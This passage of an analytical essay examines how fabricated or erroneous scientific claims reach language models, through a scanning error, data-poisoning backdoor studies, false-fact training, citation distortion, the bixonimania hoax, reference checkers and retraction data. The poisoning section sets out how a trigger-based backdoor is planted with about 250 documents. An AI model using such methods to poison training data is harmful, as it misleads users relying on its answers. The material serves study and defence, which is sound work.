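The best-documented case outside the laboratory involves the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique. Snoswell and colleagues trace it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Digitisation software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

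In November 2022, a Russian chemist commented on the phrase on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Alexander Magazinov then searched for it and found more papers, most with authors from Iran. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

Publishers reacted differently to papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024 over several concerns, and MDPI corrected another to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a paper on bacterial cellulose as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

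Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. They compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

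The evidence that several models absorbed a scanning error is good but not conclusive. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model trained on deliberately garbled fragments can complete a passage it never saw whole. Nobody knows how many copies of the phrase were in the training data. Continuing a snippet of the faulty text is also an easy test, and a model that passes it could still recommend ordinary scanning electron microscopy to someone who asks how to examine cellulose.

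It is less certain that models have put the phrase into new papers. It became more common in the 2020s, and Magazinov suspected that a model had learned it and that a network of fraudulent authors then plagiarised the model's text. One of the papers matched a Telegram advertisement offering authorship for sale, so a paper mill was probably involved. But the papers from 2017 and 2019 came before ChatGPT, and some later ones may repeat the translation error or copy earlier papers.

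### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to see how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

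The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. If a fixed number is enough, a larger corpus gives no protection. Somebody uploaded more than six times as many ghost-authored records to Zenodo as the 250 documents the attack needed.

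But the result doesn't show that 250 fake papers would make a model say that the extract prevents migraine. The trigger is an arbitrary string that hardly occurs elsewhere in the corpus, so no other training text follows it with something different. The model only has to learn that random tokens come after this string. The gibberish contains no factual claim, and a user who never types the trigger never sees it.

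*Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. The prompt could be "In people who took the extract, migraines became", with "less frequent" and "no less frequent" as the continuations. A model that had learned the false claim should also prefer it in other wordings, other tasks and perhaps other languages. Unlike the trigger, words such as "migraine" and "extract" occur in a vast number of other documents, many of which train the model towards different continuations.

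Souly and colleagues also tested other backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Both behaviours depend on a trigger, so these tests don't measure what a model believes either.

### How many documents a false fact needs

Two studies further trained existing models on documents written to support false facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that getting a model to accept a false fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested 40 false facts on the model Qwen3-8B, which accepted 8% of them after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. It may have accepted some of the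 first 8% even without this training.

| Experiment | What the model picked up | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 (100 failed) |
| Alber and colleagues | More harmful medical answers | 2,000 |
| *Believe It or Not* | A particular false fact | Typically 2,000 to 10,000 |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | Some of 40 false facts | 100 per fact for a 28% belief rate |

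In the last two experiments, the false documents were concentrated at the end of training. In an ordinary corpus, a paper appears among trillions of other tokens, so these numbers probably overstate how easily a model would learn from it.

Researchers disagree about how much dilution helps. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters, up to 256 times each. The models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was more at risk in a corpus of 100 billion tokens than in one of 500 billion. Souly and colleagues found that corpus size had almost no effect. The results may differ because recalling one exact passage is harder than learning a crude pattern that hundreds of documents share. A claim about migraine that several papers make in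 different words falls somewhere between the two.

### What can undo the damage

Further training on clean text weakens some of what a model has learned. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the switch to German became slowly less reliable over at least 1,700 more training steps. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget inserted text that appears only early in training. Before releasing a model, developers also train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive this training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not correct a false claim about a herb, because the model would have no reason to refuse an ordinary question about the herb.

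Filtering works best on errors that somebody has already found. Developers could drop every document that contains "vegetative electron microscopy", but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. The migraine paper contains no such phrase. Alber and colleagues screened the models' answers instead, comparing them with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about one in five of its warnings was wrong. It would be least useful for a herb that the database doesn't cover.

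Conflicting evidence is probably the best protection. *Layer of Truth* varies the poison ratio, the share of statements about a fact that are false. That ratio would be roughly 2.5% for the common migraine drug, with one fabricated paper among 40, and about 75% for the extract, with three among four. Such a small and lopsided literature would give a model little basis for favoring the truth, if it learned anything about the extract at all.

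The fifth premise therefore has good support when thousands of documents repeat a claim, but not when only a few papers do. One migraine paper in a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably leave no usable trace. A trace would be more likely if other sites copied the paper, if later papers restated its result, or if a developer gave a model extra training on a small scholarly collection. The nonsense phrase suggests that rare text can sometimes persist. But none of these experiments placed a handful of false papers about an obscure subject in a full-sized corpus, which would be the migraine paper's situation. A single paper is much more likely to affect an answer through search, where it only has to rank among the first few results.

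## How repetition can make an unsupported claim look confirmed

Suppose a chatbot recommends the herbal extract and lists five sources: the migraine paper, a reworded copy by the same uploader, two reviews that cite it, and a health website that summarises one of the reviews. All five rely on a trial that nobody ran, but a user will probably trust the answer more with five sources than with one. This is apparent validation, and the sixth premise is that people, or later models, will count such sources as separate support.

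### Five reports and five copies

Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake can be. It gives the odds that a claim is true after new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a positive report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Five independent reports multiply the original odds by 3 five times, raising them to 243 to 9, or a chance of about 96%.

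If the other four reports copy the first, they would exist whether or not the claim is true, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the claim's probability stays at 25%.

| The five reports | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent studies | 243 | 96% |
| One study and four copies | 3 | 25% |
| One invented study and four copies | 1 | 10% |

The last row describes the migraine paper. Its uploader would have reported success whether or not the extract works, so even the original paper is no evidence that it does.

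Readers usually don't know which row they are in, and a small suspicion of copying should change their minds a lot. Suppose a study comes out positive 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and a reader sees a 10% chance that all five reports come from one study. Five positive reports then have a probability of

- 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.130 if the claim is true
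- 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.020 if it is false.

The ratio is about 6.4, so the reader should give the claim a 42% chance of being true, far below 96%. Copies always agree, which five independent studies of a false claim would almost never do.

Repeating a claim adds some evidence when the person citing it has checked the source, as when a reviewer examines a trial's records and would have left the trial out if it were bad. But many researchers paste in references without checking them, and their citations add almost nothing.

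### A belief that grew without new data

People mistook repetition for confirmation long before chatbots existed. The best-documented case concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that made a statement on the subject and mapped the 675 citations given for those statements.

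Ten of the papers contained the most important data, which came from patients' muscle. Four of them supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

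Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain this neglect, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones. One of those two papers never received another citation from the laboratory's members, although they made 104 citations to other data papers on beta amyloid.

Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of references linking one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, because each new paper that cited a review also connected to everything the review cited. By the end of that period, there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. A single review was on 63% of all paths. One research group wrote four reviews that contained no new data, and 95% of all paths went through them.

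Some citations also misstated what the cited paper had reported. One paper had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths over the next ten years. In another case, authors had suggested that deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and later papers cited them as showing that the deposits come first. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, because citation alone turned the hypothesis into a fact. Nine of the 37 citations supporting that claim led to papers that didn't discuss it.

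Greenberg tested whether selective citing could explain the belief's authority by simulating a network in which papers making the supportive claim also cited comparable critical papers. In that network, five of the six neglected papers ranked as authorities alongside the supportive ones. The belief also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg requested 27 proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained the same kinds of distortion.

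The study covers one claim in one speciality, so it can't show how common the pattern is. It also measured belief and did not test whether beta amyloid injures muscle. But other researchers have found similar networks elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes one among studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In that network, an article questioning the operation was cited only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two popular claims about irrigation through thousands of documents and counted the citation chains that ended in a document that either gave no source or didn't make the claim.

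### When journals publish too few negative results

Even independent experiments can lead a field to accept a false claim if journals publish mostly positive results. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues modelled this in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016). In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers update their belief after each published result. Once belief passes a high threshold, such as 99.9%, the field treats the claim as fact and stops testing it. If belief falls below a low threshold, the field drops the claim.

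The readers use Bayes' rule. Let α be the chance that a test of a false claim comes out positive, and β the chance that a test of a true claim comes out negative. After k published papers, of which y are positive,

ln(odds) = ln(initial odds) + y · d₁ + (k − y) · d₀

where d₁ = ln((1 − β) / α) and d₀ = ln(β / (1 − α)).

Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each positive paper raises the log-odds that the claim is true by d₁, and each negative paper lowers them by the size of d₀. With a false positive rate (α) of 5% and a false negative rate (β) of 40%, a positive paper multiplies the odds by 12, while a negative one divides them by only about 2.4.

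The readers' mistake is to assume that journals publish everything. Let ρ be the chance that a negative result gets published, relative to a positive one. For a false claim, the share of published tests that are positive is

ω = α / (α + (1 − α)ρ)

and the average change in log odds per paper is ω · d₁ + (1 − ω) · d₀. If this is above zero, belief in the false claim tends to rise as more research appears. Setting it to zero gives the break-even rate of publication:

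ρ* = α · d₁ / ((1 − α) · |d₀|)

For the error rates above, ρ* is about 15%. Suppose researchers test a false claim 200 times and get 10 positive and 190 negative results. If journals publish all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 10 papers for the claim and 19 against it. The odds that the claim is true still rise about 4,500-fold, because a positive paper shifts them more than a negative one does. If journals publish a fifth of the negative results, readers see 38 papers against the claim, and the odds fall about 3,000-fold.

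Nissen and colleagues' own calculations with these error rates give a slightly higher figure. They found that a false claim is likely to become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The break-even rate varies with the quality of the tests, and also with whether readers know that quality:

| Actual false positive rate (α) | Rate readers assume | False negative rate (β) | Break-even rate (ρ*) |
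|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| 25% | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% | 59% |

Real publication rates can fall in this range. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 registered studies of antidepressants. Journals had published 37 of the 38 positive studies, but they had published only 3 of the 24 negative ones as negative, which is about 13% of the rate for positive studies. They had published another five negative studies as positive.

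Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't necessarily help. If the average published paper moves belief in the wrong direction, waiting for more papers makes the wrong result more certain.

The table's last row describes researchers who try many analyses and report the one that works, which raises their false positive rate far above the stated 5%. Fabricated papers have a similar effect. Suppose one in five reports on a false claim is a fabricated positive result and the rest are honest tests with a 5% false positive rate. The overall false positive rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, and journals would have to publish more than half of all negative results to keep belief in the claim from rising. Nobody knows the share of fabricated reports in any field, but it could easily be this high on a subject with only a handful of papers.

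In the model, true claims are nearly always accepted, and false ones are accepted much less often if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance. There is some evidence that this happens. Early papers in evolutionary ecology all reported that symmetrical animals were more attractive or more successful at mating, and negative findings became common only after the idea was well established. The model may be too pessimistic because it treats each claim in isolation. A false claim eventually conflicts with other findings, and a paper that resolves the conflict is easy to publish.

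### What changes when models write and summarise

The network Greenberg described took many authors 15 years to build. With a language model, one person could produce something like it in a week. Someone who wanted five papers on the extract used to have to write them, or copy one and risk detection by plagiarism software. A model can write five versions with different wording, author names and patient numbers, so that they look like separate studies. To recognize them as copies, a reader would have to notice something they share, such as an implausible dose or the same uploading account.

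Agreement between chatbots is also weaker evidence than it seems. Three chatbots might give the same answer to the migraine question because developers train their models on overlapping text. Several models from different companies have completed the same nonsense phrase about electron microscopy. Search tools may also give all three chatbots the same Zenodo record. In the Bayes' rule example, the chance that the answers share one source is then well above 10%. Nobody knows how often different models give the same false answers about obscure scientific claims, so the exact chance can't be estimated reliably.

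Models can also drop the hedges that show how weak a claim is, much as authors in Greenberg's network did. Chauhan cites a finding that models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden a scientific claim. Small losses add up when one summary becomes the source for another. If 80% of the claims that still have the word "may" keep it at each step, only about a third will have it after five steps.

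AI agents now read and cite the work of other agents. Chauhan describes two ways this could make a claim appear validated. In "ghost evidence accumulation", several systems draw on the same one-sided literature, and each finds partial support for the same false hypothesis. Later systems then cite these results as if they were independent. No single paper has to be fraudulent, so the problem is hard to find by checking papers one at a time. In "replication laundering", one system cites another's claim as prior evidence, and the repeated claim is then treated as confirmation, although nobody has run a new experiment.

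Chauhan starts from publication bias, so the argument would apply even if archives contained no machine-written papers. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful, minus the share that are true or have been successfully replicated. In psychology, about 92% of hypotheses are reported as successful, but a well-known project successfully replicated only about 36% of 100 studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

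Chauhan acknowledges that these figures are rough. The psychology estimate for the whole field is based on only 100 studies, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The three fields are also among those with the best-known replication problems. Chauhan expects much smaller gaps in parts of mathematics and engineering.

An automated system could revive a discredited claim such as ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early studies supported the idea, but a large 2016 replication across several laboratories found little effect. An AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion and cite real sources for every step. An automated reviewer might then rate the proposal highly for being well supported.

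Chauhan presents this case as hypothetical and concedes that the evidence for replication laundering is structural, meaning the necessary parts exist but nobody has observed the whole loop. Shared preprint servers for AI agents would be a natural place to look for it.

### The disease that nobody had

The closest thing to a full test of these ideas so far involves a made-up disease. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. They described it in two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server run by the publisher MDPI.

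| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that mentions the disease |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

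The team filled both preprints with jokes so that any human reader would see they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claims that software can diagnose the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy, but also states that "this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and reports funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

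Neither abstract admits that the work is invented, and both read like ordinary research summaries. A search tool that passes only abstracts to a model would therefore leave out every plain admission. A specialist could still spot errors in the abstracts. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The abstract of *Bixonimania* also mentions skin types Q and Z, although the Fitzpatrick scale it refers to has only types I to VI.

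The reference lists also make the disease look better established than two papers alone could. Each preprint cites three sources with "bixonimania" in the title or the organisation's name, including a case study on circadian rhythms, a paper on blue light filters and a "Bixonimania Research Foundation". A reader who opened just one preprint would think several groups were already studying the disease.

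Chatbots soon repeated the claim. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

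Osmanovic Thunström described her conversations with the chatbots in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. When she reported pink eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania, the made-up disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, so a patient who kept asking would have been the most likely to hear of it.

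The claim then reached a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in northern India. Patients with more severe dark circles tended to spend more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and adds that research on the mechanism is under way, citing a source for this.

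This one sentence made it look as if evidence from real patients supported the invented disease. The study's data were about screen time and dark circles in general, and no participant had been diagnosed with bixonimania. But a reader or a model could easily take the paper as a second, independent piece of evidence that the disease exists.

### What the experiment demonstrates

The experiment's main strength is that nobody had heard of bixonimania before March 2024. With an ordinary false claim, it is hard to know which document misled a chatbot, or whether the chatbot made a mistake on its own. A chatbot might also invent a meaning for an unknown word, but it would be very unlikely to connect bixonimania with blue light by chance, so Gemini's answer almost certainly goes back to the team's documents.

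The case supports some of the premises well. The archive kept the second preprint online for 23 months. The claim entered at least one peer-reviewed paper, and several chatbots repeated it. All this happened even though the fabrication was far cruder than a serious one would be.

This case is weaker evidence about training. Outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot got its information about the disease from its weights or from a live search. The dates suggest that at least the first answers came from a search, because they appeared within about six weeks of the first blog post, which was probably too soon for the post to have been in the training data.

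The dates also make the preprints' role less certain. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so some of the April answers may have come before it. Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots picked up both the blogs and the preprints, and that she was surprised they picked up the preprints. But the blogs alone might have been enough at first, since there was no other information about the disease online. The preprints probably mattered more for the *Cureus* paper, because a dermatologist is less likely to cite a blog post.

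Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the journal citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That would be apparent validation in the sense of the sixth premise. This is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after the paper appeared, and Copilot and Gemini were already treating the disease as real seven months before it did.

Because people planted the claim on purpose, the experiment can't show how often this happens on its own, and it doesn't test the first premise, about how many unsupported papers enter archives. It also followed only one claim. Inventing 50 diseases and reporting how many reached chatbots would give a much better idea of the risk.

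Exposing the hoax corrected the record. *Cureus* retracted the paper, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content", and several chatbots changed their answers after the report in *Nature*. News articles about the hoax now fill the former data void. But this correction depended on the inventor explaining what she had done. Someone who made up a trial to sell an extract would keep quiet, and the migraine paper contains no jokes that could alert a journalist to a fabrication.

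### Replication, experts and better models

The most natural objection to the sixth premise is that replication should expose false claims, because copying a claim can't change the result of a new experiment. This works well where tests are easy and other people depend on the result. A programmer can rerun code in minutes, a proof assistant can recheck a theorem, and people who try a faulty laboratory method will soon find that it doesn't work.

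Replication is weakest in clinical medicine, where a trial can take years and cost millions. A company has little reason to pay for a new trial of a herb that it can't patent. Someone who repeats a formulaic study of a public health dataset on the same data will find the same chance correlation. A negative result must also be published to have any effect, as Nissen and colleagues' model shows. Many false claims may go untested while chatbots continue to repeat them.

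Experts are another defence because they often recognise absurd claims in their field. Any eye specialist who read the bixonimania preprints would have stopped trusting them at the mention of the Starship Enterprise. This defence fails if specialists don't read what they cite, as the *Cureus* paper suggests can happen, or if the claim sounds plausible. It also does little to protect people who ask a chatbot about their health without seeing a doctor.

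Expertise can be least reliable in small specialities where one group dominates. The researchers in Greenberg's network were experts on muscle disease, and their reviews spread the belief. An outsider who wanted to check it would have found the same few names everywhere. Unsupported claims are less likely to take hold in large fields with rival groups, such as particle physics, because a rival gains from showing that a famous result is wrong. Claims that span two fields are even harder to check, because a computer scientist who writes about eyelids may not know the Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist may not know how to judge the software.

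Better models should help too. The chatbots that treated bixonimania as real in 2024 are out of date, and a current model that read either preprint in full would probably detect the jokes. A capable model can also trace a citation chain to its source much faster than a person can, a task that took Greenberg a large study. Models that routinely did this could make apparent validation rarer than it was before chatbots.

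Models may not do so by default. Chauhan cites an older result in which a small OpenAI model wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers. None of the reports mentioned these problems. In the experiment with altered datasets, agents running much newer models also usually missed the problem with the data unless the researchers told them to check where it came from.

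Better models will probably make the most difference in mathematics and computing. They will help least with clinical trials, field observations and interviews, because a text can be consistent in every detail even if the patients or witnesses never existed. A model could trace all five sources for the herbal extract back to the migraine paper and correctly count them as one, but still fail to detect that the migraine paper is worthless as evidence.

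## Checks that could interrupt the process

Someone could stop an unsupported claim at several points between the author's submission and a chatbot's answer. At submission, the earliest point, journals and conferences now run software that looks up the references in a manuscript.

### Reference checks at submission

ICLR received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 conference. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, screened more than 700,000 citations in these submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. According to ICLR (2026), the checking system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged citations of foreign-language papers when authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people therefore checked every flagged paper. The conference rejected papers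 with citations confirmed to be invented and let authors appeal, but it declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers it had rejected for this reason.

Other organisations check at different stages and impose different penalties:

| Organisation | What it checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Submissions | Rejection after human checks, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | Final versions of accepted papers | Rejection after experts confirm the problem |
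| EMNLP 2026 | Every reference in every submission | Rejection, and a ban on submitting in 2026 and 2027 |
| IOP Publishing | Submissions to its journals | Staff investigate |
| Frontiers | Submissions, with its own software | Staff investigate about 5% of manuscripts |
| Springer Nature | Submissions | Withdrawal if references prove invented |
| Taylor & Francis, Sage | Submissions | Revision or rejection |

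ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, and later required their authors to resubmit through the normal process. The rule at EMNLP, another language-processing conference, comes from GPTZero, which supplies the conference's software. Senior members of the programme committee verify the flags.

Some evidence suggests that such checks work. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a checker, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. He has a product to sell, and editors also reject weak manuscripts for other reasons, so the checks can't account for the whole difference. STM (2026), the publishers' trade association, runs a shared screening service that covers 200,000 papers a month and intercepts about 1,000 suspected paper-mill submissions. Some of those suspicions may be mistaken.

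In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) put the cost of one large software scan at about $0.04 a paper. Manual checking costs far more. Xu and colleagues needed a team of 16 and about a month to check 2,530 flags.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Let π be the share of references that are invented, d the share of those that a checker catches, and f the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags. The share of its flags that are right is then

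πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 0.3% of a million references are invented, 3,000 are invented and 997,000 are genuine. A checker that catches 95% of the invented references and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would produce 2,850 correct flags and 9,970 false ones, so only about 22% of its flags would be correct. Most flags would be false despite the checker's low error rates because genuine references are about 332 times as common as invented ones.

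Real checkers do worse. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested a range of them on genuine and faulty references, most of the faulty ones made for the test. The table applies the formula to some of their results.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine ones wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are faulty | If 0.3% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 66% | 22% |
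| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Two-stage check | 99% | 4% | 35% | 7% |

Database searches did not solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when every source lacks the work or the details conflict. Without searches, GPT-5.1 also did worse on recent papers, wrongly flagging 76% of genuine references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% in the main test. The two Claude models with the latest training data showed almost no such increase, and newer models may do better still.

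A detection rate alone is weak evidence that a checker works. The program in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) caught 94 of 100 fabricated references, but the test included no genuine ones, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the 12,820 flags in the example go to another checker that keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones. About 2,708 true alarms and 997 false ones remain, so 73% of the remaining flags are correct. At five minutes a flag, the time people spend reviewing them falls from about 1,070 hours to 310. The gain depends on the two checkers making different mistakes, but a book chapter missing from one index may well be missing from the next.

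In rough outline, the two-stage check in the table uses a program to compare each reference with databases, then passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. Kim and colleagues wrote the program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second model with web search re-examined 75 citations that the first check had classed as hallucinated and found that eight were real.

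People still have to make the final decision, because 73% would mean that about one accusation in four was false. Even the papers that look worst need human review. Naddaf and Quill checked by hand the 100 papers that Grounded AI's software ranked most suspicious out of more than 4,000. They confirmed an invalid reference in 65, cleared 22 and couldn't settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

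A reference check would do almost nothing about the migraine paper, because the paper exists and its own references may all be real. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that invented references are "low-hanging fruit" compared with AI-generated citations that are inaccurate or biased (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). In *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here’s how we’re tackling it*, Eggleton (2026) describes paper mills that sell packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. Those citations point to real papers, so a reference check would pass them.

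### Labels and dates in the DOI record

Publishers and repositories could include a label for AI involvement in the metadata when they register a DOI. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that authors usually disclose whether they used AI, but rarely where they used it or how anyone reviewed the output. He proposes a structured description that can apply to a whole document or a single paragraph.

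For a label like this to reach a search tool, publishers have to collect it, DOI records need a field for it and indexes have to copy it. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) lets publishers decide which uses authors must declare only to editors and reviewers, and which they must declare to readers. A declaration that only editors and reviewers see won't reach an index. Metadata formats also change slowly. Feeney (2026), in *Schema 5.5 now available*, announced that Crossref records can describe more specific contributor roles, such as software development or data analysis. Crossref still accepts the older format and expects members to adopt the new one gradually.

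A yes-or-no label for AI use would be close to useless in biomedicine, where Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 89% of the newest papers. A search tool that excluded every labelled paper would lose most of the recent literature, and the person who uploaded the migraine paper could simply not declare AI use. Labels would be more useful when authors are honest. If the metadata marked an essay as speculative, the warning could survive when an index copied only the title and abstract.

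DataCite's registration dates are harder to fake because depositors can't edit them, and they exposed the backdated ghost-authored records on Zenodo. An index could automatically compare each record's registration date with its stated publication date, using data it already downloads. To spare honest deposits of old articles, it could flag a large gap only if the record also claims a journal publication without linking to it. This check wouldn't flag the migraine paper if its uploader entered the true date.

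### Passing on retractions

After publication, the most useful warning is a retraction notice that software can read. In *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), NISO, a standards organisation for libraries and publishers, recommends how to create, share and display the metadata for these notices.

Adding retraction data can greatly reduce how many retracted papers an AI search tool cites. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes how reporters asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. In June 2025, Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from sources including publishers, web crawling and the Retraction Watch database. When the reporters repeated the test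 in August, Consensus cited five. Elicit was already removing papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted, while Ai2 said that its tool did not automatically detect retracted papers.

A stricter test gave worse results. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers market for research, did so for none. The standard was demanding, since a tool also had to explain why the journal had retracted the paper. But the tools also included retracted papers in general overviews without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases. The researchers used the July version of Consensus, so they may have missed its improvement.

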